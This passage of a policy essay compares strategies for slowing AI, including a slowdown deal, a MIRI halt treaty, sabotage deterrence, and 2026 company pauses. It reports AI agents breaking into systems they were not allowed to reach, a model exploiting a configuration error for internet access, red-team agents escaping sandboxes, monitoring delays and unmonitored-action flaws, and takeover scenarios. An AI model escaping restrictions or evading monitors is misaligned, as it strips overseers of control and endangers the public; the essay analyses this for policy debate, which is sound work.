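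According to the proposal, bad decisions are the most likely cause of failure. Regulators might approve a dangerous system believing it was safe, especially in the early years, when they had the least experience. Publishing research would help, since a company's competitors would have a strong incentive to point out its mistakes. But an expert consensus can still be wrong, and governments may ignore a correct one.

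### Would the US and China agree?

China has good reasons to accept a slowdown. It is behind in AI, and Alexander thinks it would welcome an agreement that turned a likely defeat into a tie. Kokotajlo is less sure that Chinese leaders currently see it this way. They may think that time is on their side and that the risk of losing control of AI is small. He expects them to become more interested if they realise that the American lead in compute will last until superintelligence arrives.

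The terms that attract China could make the deal unacceptable to Washington. In the story, America's share of the world's compute falls from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China also gets access to every published American algorithm. Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, China's industrial strength could help it win the race that followed, perhaps leaving one dictator in control of the world. Even if the chips were destroyed, China would keep the algorithms and probably its improved chip technology. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of a global dictatorship.

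Kokotajlo replies that the US has more compute than China throughout the story. He also doubts that current secrecy protects much, because he assumes that Chinese intelligence has already deeply infiltrated the American AI companies. If he is right, publishing research would give away less than it seems to.

Friedman mainly objects that inspections can show whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to continue. A government might sign in 2029 because it feared losing the race, then change its mind after an election or a technical breakthrough. Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to keep countries complying, so this objection is only as strong as Davidson's doubts that anyone would carry out the threat.

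Domestic politics could also develop differently. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a government frightened of AI companies might take them over. Richard Ngo, another critic, expects that domestic concerns will influence AI policy more than competition with China will. Kokotajlo largely agrees and now wishes the story had begun with American regulation.

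He suggests a rule that companies use at most 20% of their compute for research and training, and the rest for serving customers. Today, research and training use perhaps half. He guesses this would slow AI progress by 25–50%. He thinks Chinese companies would slow down too, because they copy so much from American ones. The US could start immediately, without waiting for new inspection technology, and would have more credibility when it asked China to do the same. The rule would not stop an intelligence explosion by itself, because 20% of a very large amount of compute is still a lot.

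### The authors' own odds

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Around ten began with the US and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and on average these went much better than the rest. Some still ended badly. In one, governments restricted compute without checking how companies used it, and alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Such games are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, but not for estimating how likely each failure is.

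The authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He thinks AI will more likely than not turn against people under present conditions, so 50% is used here as an illustrative risk without the plan. A 5% chance of adoption would then lower the overall risk to about 48%, and a 20% chance would lower it to 43%.

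## Would a complete halt be safer?

Plan A relies on researchers learning to align superintelligence while AI keeps improving. In comments that Zvi reprints, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that people working on alignment with AI's help would settle on wrong answers. He thinks that probably nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would push ahead rather than accept this. He would prefer a halt, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

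Under a halt, nobody can resume AI development until others agree that it is safe, whereas a slowdown lets AI keep improving unless someone shows that the next step is too dangerous. This difference matters most if a faulty alignment method could pass every available test.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok questions whether a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone how to make Anthropic's Mythos safe. He points out that alignment research has advanced alongside AI's abilities. This is a stronger objection to a halt than to Plan A, which lets AI reach top-expert level before the long pause. During a halt, researchers could still study existing models, but not problems that appear only in more capable ones.

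### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 15-article treaty that could halt AI progress for decades. All four authors work at MIRI.

Article I commits members not to build superintelligence, and Article II defines the terms. Under Article III, the US and China run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body handles the details and can make urgent changes that last 30 days without the council's approval. The authors want every country to join. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else did.

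Article IV limits how many calculations developers can use to train a model. The last column shows how long 16 H100 chips would need to reach each limit.

| Calculations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | About a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Up to two years |
| Over 10^24 | Banned | Over two years |
| Over 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned | Over ten weeks |

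DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train its R1 model, so the ban would cover models that already existed in 2025. The limit is low because, as Scher says in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. For training runs in the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the code and data, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

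Articles V to VII deal with chips. Owners would have 120 days to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory and check how owners used them, by methods similar to Plan A's. Companies could keep running existing models, including today's chatbots. Scher and colleagues expect investigators to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they aren't sure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

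### Banning research

The draft differs most from Plan A in Article VIII, which bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. Article VIII also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to train AI across many small sites. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

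The authors dislike this part of their proposal but think a halt would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that takes two years on 16 H100s today would take three days on the same chips five years from now, and about 18 minutes ten years from now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

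Article IX describes how governments would check that researchers were obeying the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new kind of AI in secret. A ban would therefore work best against research that needs large teams and experiments.

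### Enforcement and ending the halt

Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country per year. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council had unanimously approved the inspection. China and the US could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory, though each could still use its own spies and satellites to monitor the other.

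Article XI gives a country accused of cheating five days to explain itself. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, Article XII allows any member to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres, including in countries that never joined. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. The paper cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes provide little evidence of how a nuclear power outside the agreement would respond.

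The last three articles cover testing, revisions and withdrawal. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The agreement has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor.

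One of the draft's assumptions already looks out of date. In 2025 the authors thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so they concentrated on controlling training. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up research considerably. If a halt left such models running, inspectors would also need to check what people used them for. The authors warn that this would be much harder than checking for new training, and might become impossible as AI improves.

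### Building an off switch first

Governments could prepare for a halt before they agree that they need one. They would build what MIRI's *Summary* of Barnett and Scher's research agenda calls an "off switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects and check that nobody had started others. MIRI expects this to take years. If an AI disaster then frightened governments, they could order a short pause and use it to arrange a longer one.

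Scher and colleagues recommend starting by locating the world's AI chips, developing chips with built-in controls and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. Most of this work would also help Plan A, so a government could begin before choosing between a halt and a slowdown.

Countries would still have to decide when to use the switch, and they might get no warning before a catastrophe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests agreeing in advance on events that would make people more open to a slowdown or pause, such as unemployment above 25%. People who think the fears about AI are exaggerated could accept this because they wouldn't expect the events to happen. Zvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have ignored many earlier red lines.

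### Plan S and more drastic versions

*AI 2040* includes a complete halt among its alternatives and calls it Plan S, for "Shut It All Down". Lifland, a co-author, is most sympathetic to a version that stops AI progress for at least three to five years and then resumes it more slowly than Plan A would. Even if the deal were very secure, he would probably want superintelligence within 30 to 100 years because of the background risk from pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects.

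Supporters of Plan S argue that a ban on new training is simpler to run. Under Plan A, regulators have to keep judging whether the next system is safe, and one bad decision could be fatal. Lifland agrees that the opening phase of Plan S would be harder to get wrong. But regulators would face the same judgements when training resumed, although they would have had more time to prepare.

A more drastic version would destroy most AI chips and the machines that make them. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Without the existing chips and factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build enough computing power, giving others much longer to stop it. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because the chips still have safe uses and because the researchers think monitoring can work. Destroying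 the factories would also make other advanced electronics scarcer.

Any chips that survived would become more valuable to anyone cheating. In Plan A's story, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would be only 0.05% of the world's compute at the start of 2029. If all other chips had been destroyed, that stock might power the largest AI project on Earth.

Some supporters of a long halt want to use the time to make people more intelligent, and so more likely to solve alignment. The most optimistic expect embryo selection or gene editing to raise intelligence by two standard deviations (about 30 IQ points) or more, but nobody has shown that this is possible. If a safe method were ready in 15 years and the first children started work as researchers at 25, the halt would have to last 40 years.

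### Would a halt last?

Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that an international deal would collapse or become badly weakened within five years, or about 9% a year. If that rate stayed constant, a deal would have a 39% chance of lasting ten years, 6% of lasting 30 and 2% of lasting 40. He guesses that a halt would be more fragile than Plan A, because under Plan A better AI could help countries develop technology that made the deal more stable.

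The record of other bans is mixed. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, but no country has had reason to expect military dominance from cloning. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, yet North Korea withdrew from it and built a bomb. The world survived that failure, but a single country that built a misaligned superintelligence could end humanity.

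A secret project also gains more when everyone else stops. Suppose it starts level with the open projects and advances at a tenth of today's pace. After ten years, it will have made one year's progress at today's pace. It will lead the world if the open projects have halted, but it will be one year's progress behind them if they have continued at a fifth of today's pace. However, the secret project would have to make most of its discoveries itself under a research ban, whereas under Plan A it could copy published ones.

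### Freedom and lost benefits

Naam calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism and says its restrictions violate at least the spirit of America's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. His objection is stronger against the MIRI draft, which would let officials track researchers from job to job and punish them for teaching a method. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates the right to free speech.

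Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence is a greater danger to freedom, because on the present course between one and ten people might control it. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly and sharing control among several countries. This reply depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect. If it is not, a halt would restrict people's freedom for nothing, and Zvi accepts that anyone who considers superintelligence unrealistic should oppose even Plan A.

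A halt would also delay the benefits of better AI. People could keep existing models and develop specialised medical ones, but they would not get the top-expert-level AI that Alexander hopes will cure many diseases during Plan A's pause. At the present rate, more than 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay, though nobody knows how many of them such AI could have saved.

### The estimates that decide between them

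The choice depends mainly on how long a deal would last and how hard alignment is. An example with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Suppose researchers need 30 years to solve alignment during a halt but only ten during a slowdown, because they have more capable AI to help them. If the deal collapses first, the risk of catastrophe is 50%. A slowdown that lasts the full ten years still carries some chance, m, that researchers have settled on a wrong answer and everyone dies. Generously to the halt, assume that its researchers make no such mistake. If c is the chance that the deal collapses before the work is finished:

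risk under a halt = 0.5 × c

risk under a slowdown = 0.5 × c + m × (1 − c)

| Chance of a fatal mistake (m) | Halt, deal fails at 9% a year | Slowdown, deal fails at 9% a year | Halt, deal fails at 1% a year | Slowdown, deal fails at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 32% | 13% | 9% |
| 20% | 47% | 38% | 13% | 23% |
| 60% | 47% | 54% | 13% | 59% |

If the deal's risk of failure is 9% a year, the halt is safer only when m is above about 42%. If the risk is 1% a year, that threshold falls to about 9%. Lifland expects deals to be fragile, which favours the slowdown, while Soares thinks a wrong answer is likely, which favours the halt.

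The example treats a collapse as equally dangerous under both plans, but Davidson's objection to Plan A suggests it would be more dangerous under the slowdown, because a failed slowdown would leave countries with more chips and more capable AI than a failed halt. In the case with m at 20% and a 9% yearly failure rate, the slowdown's total risk would rise from 38% to 51% if a collapse carried a 70% risk under the slowdown and 50% under the halt. The halt would then be slightly safer.

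## What can be done without a treaty?

Without a treaty, a government or company has to rely on what it can do alone or persuade others to copy. States can threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and a developer with a lead can use it to do safety work. Companies can also pause voluntarily, and governments can make society better able to survive attacks and accidents.

### Deterrence by sabotage

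The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that no major power can safely let a rival race for AI dominance, because the rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from starting one.

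The mildest form of sabotage is a covert operation that degrades a training run. Hackers might corrupt the training data, for example, so that developers lose weeks without knowing why. An open cyberattack on a data centre would be more serious, and a physical strike on it would be the most serious. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

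They distinguish two kinds of advantage a rival might fear. With "subnuclear dominance", a state might wreck another country's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still have to fear that country's nuclear missiles. With a "strategic monopoly", it could neutralise the missiles too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher. A strategic monopoly would give rivals a much stronger reason to act, but they might not be able to tell which advantage a project would produce.

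To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat. They also want data centres built far from cities and open enough for rivals to see what happens inside. Under MAIM, each state would use whatever means of sabotage it already had, whereas under Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, each side would agree to build its new data centres where the other could destroy them.

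The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness. Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is uncertain, because retaliation would be so terrible. Losing an AI project is much less terrible, so the threat of sabotage has to be much more certain. Suppose a state values dominance at G and would lose L if sabotage ended its attempt. Trying is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above:

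G / (G + L)

If dominance is worth 20 times as much as the project, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if the chance of losing the project exceeds 95%. If the state instead faced retaliation whose harm was five times the value of dominance, a 17% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. Sabotage that fails to deter a project can still delay it, but the rival state would have to keep attacking, and each attack could start a wider conflict.

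Rivals would also struggle to decide when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. They could draw the line when AI led 50% of a company's research, or 90%, or when it outperformed every human researcher, but nothing in the technology makes one of these the obvious choice. Hendrycks and his co-authors count defining such thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which need continual adjustment and have no purely technical solution. Announcing responses in advance would help, but only if both sides measured progress in the same way.

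Progress is also hard to see from outside. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's permission, could not say precisely how much faster Anthropic's research had become. A foreign government would have to learn more than METR did, and do it by spying. Satellites can show a new data centre but not a better algorithm. An intelligence explosion might also be over within months, leaving little time to detect it. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese intelligence has deeply infiltrated American AI companies, China may be able to see enough, but the US may not be able to see as much in China.

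Escalation is the most serious objection. A government under covert attack may not know who is responsible, and it could mistake an attack on its data centres for the start of a war. Building data centres in remote places would reduce deaths from a strike, but it might make leaders more willing to order one.

Better security could also make escalation more likely. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. These are sensible precautions against theft and rogue AI, but if every developer became very hard to hack, a state that wanted to stop a project would have fewer options short of bombing it.

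MAIM is most convincing as a warning that a visible rush for dominance could provoke attacks. It is less convincing as a plan for keeping the peace, because states would have to detect hidden progress, judge it correctly and respond with just enough force. American policy has not yet adapted to it. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American AI companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

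### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can slow down and use its lead for safety research. *AI 2040* describes three strategies for a world without a US-China deal, called Plans B, C and D. The letters follow a 2025 ranking of strategies by Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| B | The US sabotages rival projects to extend its lead | As long as the sabotage keeps working |
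| C | A responsible leading company, or the US government, spends an existing lead | Part of a lead of 1–12 months |
| D | Companies keep racing, and safety staff do what they can | Almost none beyond what the race allows |

Under Plan B, which Zvi sums up as fighting China, the US uses sabotage to stay ahead, whereas the aim of sabotage under MAIM is to stop any country from achieving dominance. If the reasoning behind MAIM is right, China would respond by sabotaging American projects, and Plan B might gain much less time than its supporters hope.

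Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, have worked out Plan C in the most detail. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's summary of their rough draft, explains that the company's leaders would accept a delay of several months but would still be inclined to take large risks to win. The company would keep improving its AI until it could take over AI research and safety research. The company would then pause, use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy, and let it run the project.

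Like Bostrom and Alexander, they favour a late pause, when more capable AI can do more of the safety work. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, keeps one month in reserve and pauses for five. People must do or check a fifth of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest ten times as fast as people would. The overall speed-up is:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) ≈ 3.6

The five-month pause then yields about 18 months of research at human speed. If the company had paused earlier, when AI did its share of the work only twice as fast as people, the same pause would have yielded about eight months. Even infinitely fast AI would yield only 25 months, because people would still have to do a fifth of the work. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers might need more than a decade to make superintelligence safe, so a pause of this length would probably not be enough.

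Greenblatt and Larsen likewise think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and they recommend the plan only as the best use of very limited time. They expect companies to be much less careful than this in practice. They think companies will probably scale up too fast, and AI will end up running things because people can no longer keep up, without companies ever deliberately handing over control.

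If Chinese progress came mostly from stolen American models and algorithms, American companies could slow down early without losing much of their lead, because China would slow down too. The roadmap calls this approach "China match". It would fail if China could make fast progress with its own research.

After a successful handover, the trustworthy AI would still have to stop less careful developers from building something dangerous. If its alignment method required few extra resources, it could give the method to everyone. If the method required many, competitors might refuse to use it, and the AI would have to develop faster than them, persuade governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. The roadmap mentions a company taking over the world as one form of sabotage, though this is one of the catastrophes that safety work is supposed to prevent.

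The company could also stop improving its AI and let a competitor overtake it. It could then use all of its staff and chips for safety work and give the results to the new leader. Stopping would show governments that the company meant its warnings. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly reject this, and the new leader might not use the results.

Under Plan D, nobody in charge is willing to slow down. If a company kept training more powerful systems regardless of what its safety staff advised, the staff might have to do their most important research on AI that was already very dangerous. Zvi says the world was on this path before Anthropic's Mythos model and mostly still is.

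### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused some of their work in 2026, usually after their own AI agents broke into systems they were not supposed to access.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | No full halt to AI development |
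| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | Main training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's two-week summer pause began after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its leading models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold beyond the two weeks, until 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that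 other research and work on customer products continued.

The company also tightened its monitoring, and automated detectors now monitor the most capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour after the problem was first detected. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covers.

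In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the faults and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

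Outsiders have not confirmed all of these repairs. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes when they published their findings in late October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

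In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic still paused some of its work in August, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

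Anthropic's November decision is more striking because no safety incident caused it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted a higher standard of safety and alignment before it trained its next model. He moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gains most of its basic abilities, from November to January. Dozens of engineers moved from work on AI's abilities to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, when one might have expected investors to push for speed. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

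These pauses show that companies can stop expensive work quickly when they want to, but they are weaker evidence that companies would stop for long enough. Even six weeks is much shorter than the several months Plan C requires. If Anthropic's research now moves twice as fast as it used to, a complete stop for six weeks in every twelve would only bring it back to its old average pace, and Anthropic has not stopped completely. Each company also decided for itself what to pause and when it was safe to resume.

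Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether (*AI leaders beg*, reprinted by Ya Libnan, 2026).

### Can companies slow down together?

Armstrong and colleagues' model explains why a company might want everyone to slow down but be afraid to do so alone. In July 2026, senior employees at several leading AI companies described this "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

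On 12 September, Amodei took up their cause in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow down, which would give customers less for their money. Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down by itself. They object to the coordination, which is what would relieve the competitive pressure. Amodei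 had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "at least enable" discussions about coordination. Even if the lawsuit fails, the threat of more lawsuits could make company lawyers wary of any firm commitment.

The government's main response was the White House accord of 29 September. Its signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These promises aren't legally binding, and the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Two months later, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

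On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay asking for legislation. He wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Independent auditors would test the models, and the government could block training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

The waiting period could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, because it would stay the same length while everything else got faster. If the returns to research are high (r = 2), ten doublings of software efficiency might take 13 months. If each doubling required a new model, the nine waits between the ten models would add 18 to 27 months, for a total of 31 to 40 months. If companies made larger jumps and needed only four models, the three waits would add just six to nine months. Companies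 could also try to avoid the wait by calling a new model an update of an old one.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. They would cap how much smarter than humans AI may become, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before going beyond each limit. They warned that even perfectly aligned AI might be uncontrollable if it was far beyond human understanding. A week earlier, Wang, who co-wrote MAIM, had said he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. However, regulators have no agreed way to measure such a gap.

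David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Big companies can easily pay for audits, but a business that adapts many small models for its customers might not be able to. Applying the rule only to the largest training runs would address much of this objection, but it would miss smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, a danger that AI safety advocates have often raised.

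The companies' appeals could be partly self-serving and still describe a real problem. They have asked for rules that would bind them as well as their competitors, and Anthropic has delayed a valuable product while it waits. The proposals would be more convincing if the companies said publicly what they had paused and let outsiders judge whether it was safe to resume.

### Talks between the US and China

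The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about slowing it down. In late September they set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for discussing AI incidents. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it AI. They may need more precise terms if they ever try to agree on limits.

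An incident channel would be useful under almost any strategy. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before China treated it as an attack. MAIM needs one because states have to communicate their red lines and tell sabotage apart from accidents.

Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but no written statement after the talks included this. He also said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Four days before he spoke, the US had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

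A promise to keep people involved in military decisions could lower the risk of an accidental war, but it would do little about AI that escapes from a company's research cluster. Neither government has accepted any limit on AI research.

### Better information for governments

Governments can also take low-regret measures, which would be worthwhile even if AI progress slowed or alignment turned out to be easy. For automated AI research, the easiest is to have companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and what their agents do without permission. Anthropic already publishes its own measure of how much of its research AI does. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a reporting law could require it to tell governments as well.

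Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss much of the danger. Most of the agents in OpenAI's July test were copies of an unreleased model. Amodei's proposal to assess models before companies use them internally is therefore more useful than adding another test before release. Independent evaluators inside the companies could also check repairs, which METR and Redwood could not do at OpenAI.

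These measures would give governments earlier warning of an intelligence explosion and better evidence for deciding whether to intervene, though they would not directly slow anyone down. They might also increase competitive pressure, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so companies might report some details only to regulators.

### Stronger defences

Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin also wants the protection to be decentralised, so that people don't have to depend on one government or company for their safety.

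Against an engineered virus, several partial defences can work well together. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Cleaner indoor air that halved transmission would reduce this to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If masks also blocked 40% of the remaining transmission, each person would infect only 0.9 others and the outbreak would shrink:

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

If each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same two measures would cut that to three, so governments would need more of them. Governments can also make attacks harder to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies that make DNA to order can check orders and refuse those for known pathogens. This is cheap, but it works less well against a new pathogen that isn't on any list. Clean air would help against both known and new pathogens, including ordinary flu, so it would be valuable even if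 nobody ever released an engineered virus.

AI can already find serious software weaknesses before attackers use them. During its September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other programs rely on. Attackers could have used it to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version, so users stayed exposed for months. Governments could help by paying the maintainers of widely used free software to release repairs promptly, and by requiring essential services to install them.

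Some weaknesses would take much longer to repair. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. According to Ya Libnan, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but alarmed cryptographers formed an emergency review group. If a later AI made such an attack practical, banks, governments and phone companies would have to change their encryption, and anyone who had stored copies of messages encrypted the old way might be able to read them.

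Defensive technology can also conflict with attempts to restrict AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep advanced chips and powerful models away from terrorists, which means concentrating them among trusted companies and states. Buterin worries more about that concentration of power, while some other supporters of resilience see better defences as a reason not to restrict AI at all. Defence and restriction are easier to combine when the defensive tools are specialised. For example, a government could give every hospital an AI that detects outbreaks without giving everyone an AI that can design a virus.

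Clean air and secure software would help most against terrorists, accidents and rogue AI of moderate ability. They would help less against a superintelligence, which might attack in ways nobody had prepared for. They would do almost nothing against a leader who used personally loyal AI to take over the government that ran these defences.

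## How far can dated scenarios be trusted?

Many people have come across the idea of a critical period through dated scenarios. *AI 2027* narrates events month by month up to an AI takeover, and *AI 2040* describes year by year how governments might avoid one. Rodriguez and Cox say millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance, have read *AI 2027*.

Readers can treat a dated scenario as a forecast, a test of a policy or an attempt to persuade them, and it may work well as one and badly as another. A forecast should match events and include an estimate of how likely they are. A scenario that tests a policy only has to be plausible enough to show how the policy could fail. Persuasion is fair if readers end up believing what the evidence supports.

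Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote it partly because they knew of no good scenarios that followed AI development all the way through. Alexander, another co-writer, said in the podcast *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that they wanted to supply the "transitional fossils" between today's AI and superintelligence, so that the outcome would feel earned, as in good fiction. He said they also wanted to be right, but that forecasts like theirs usually end in humiliation.

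### The model behind the date

The date 2027 had some support from a quantitative model by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, published with the scenario in April 2025. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In June, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in full late that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

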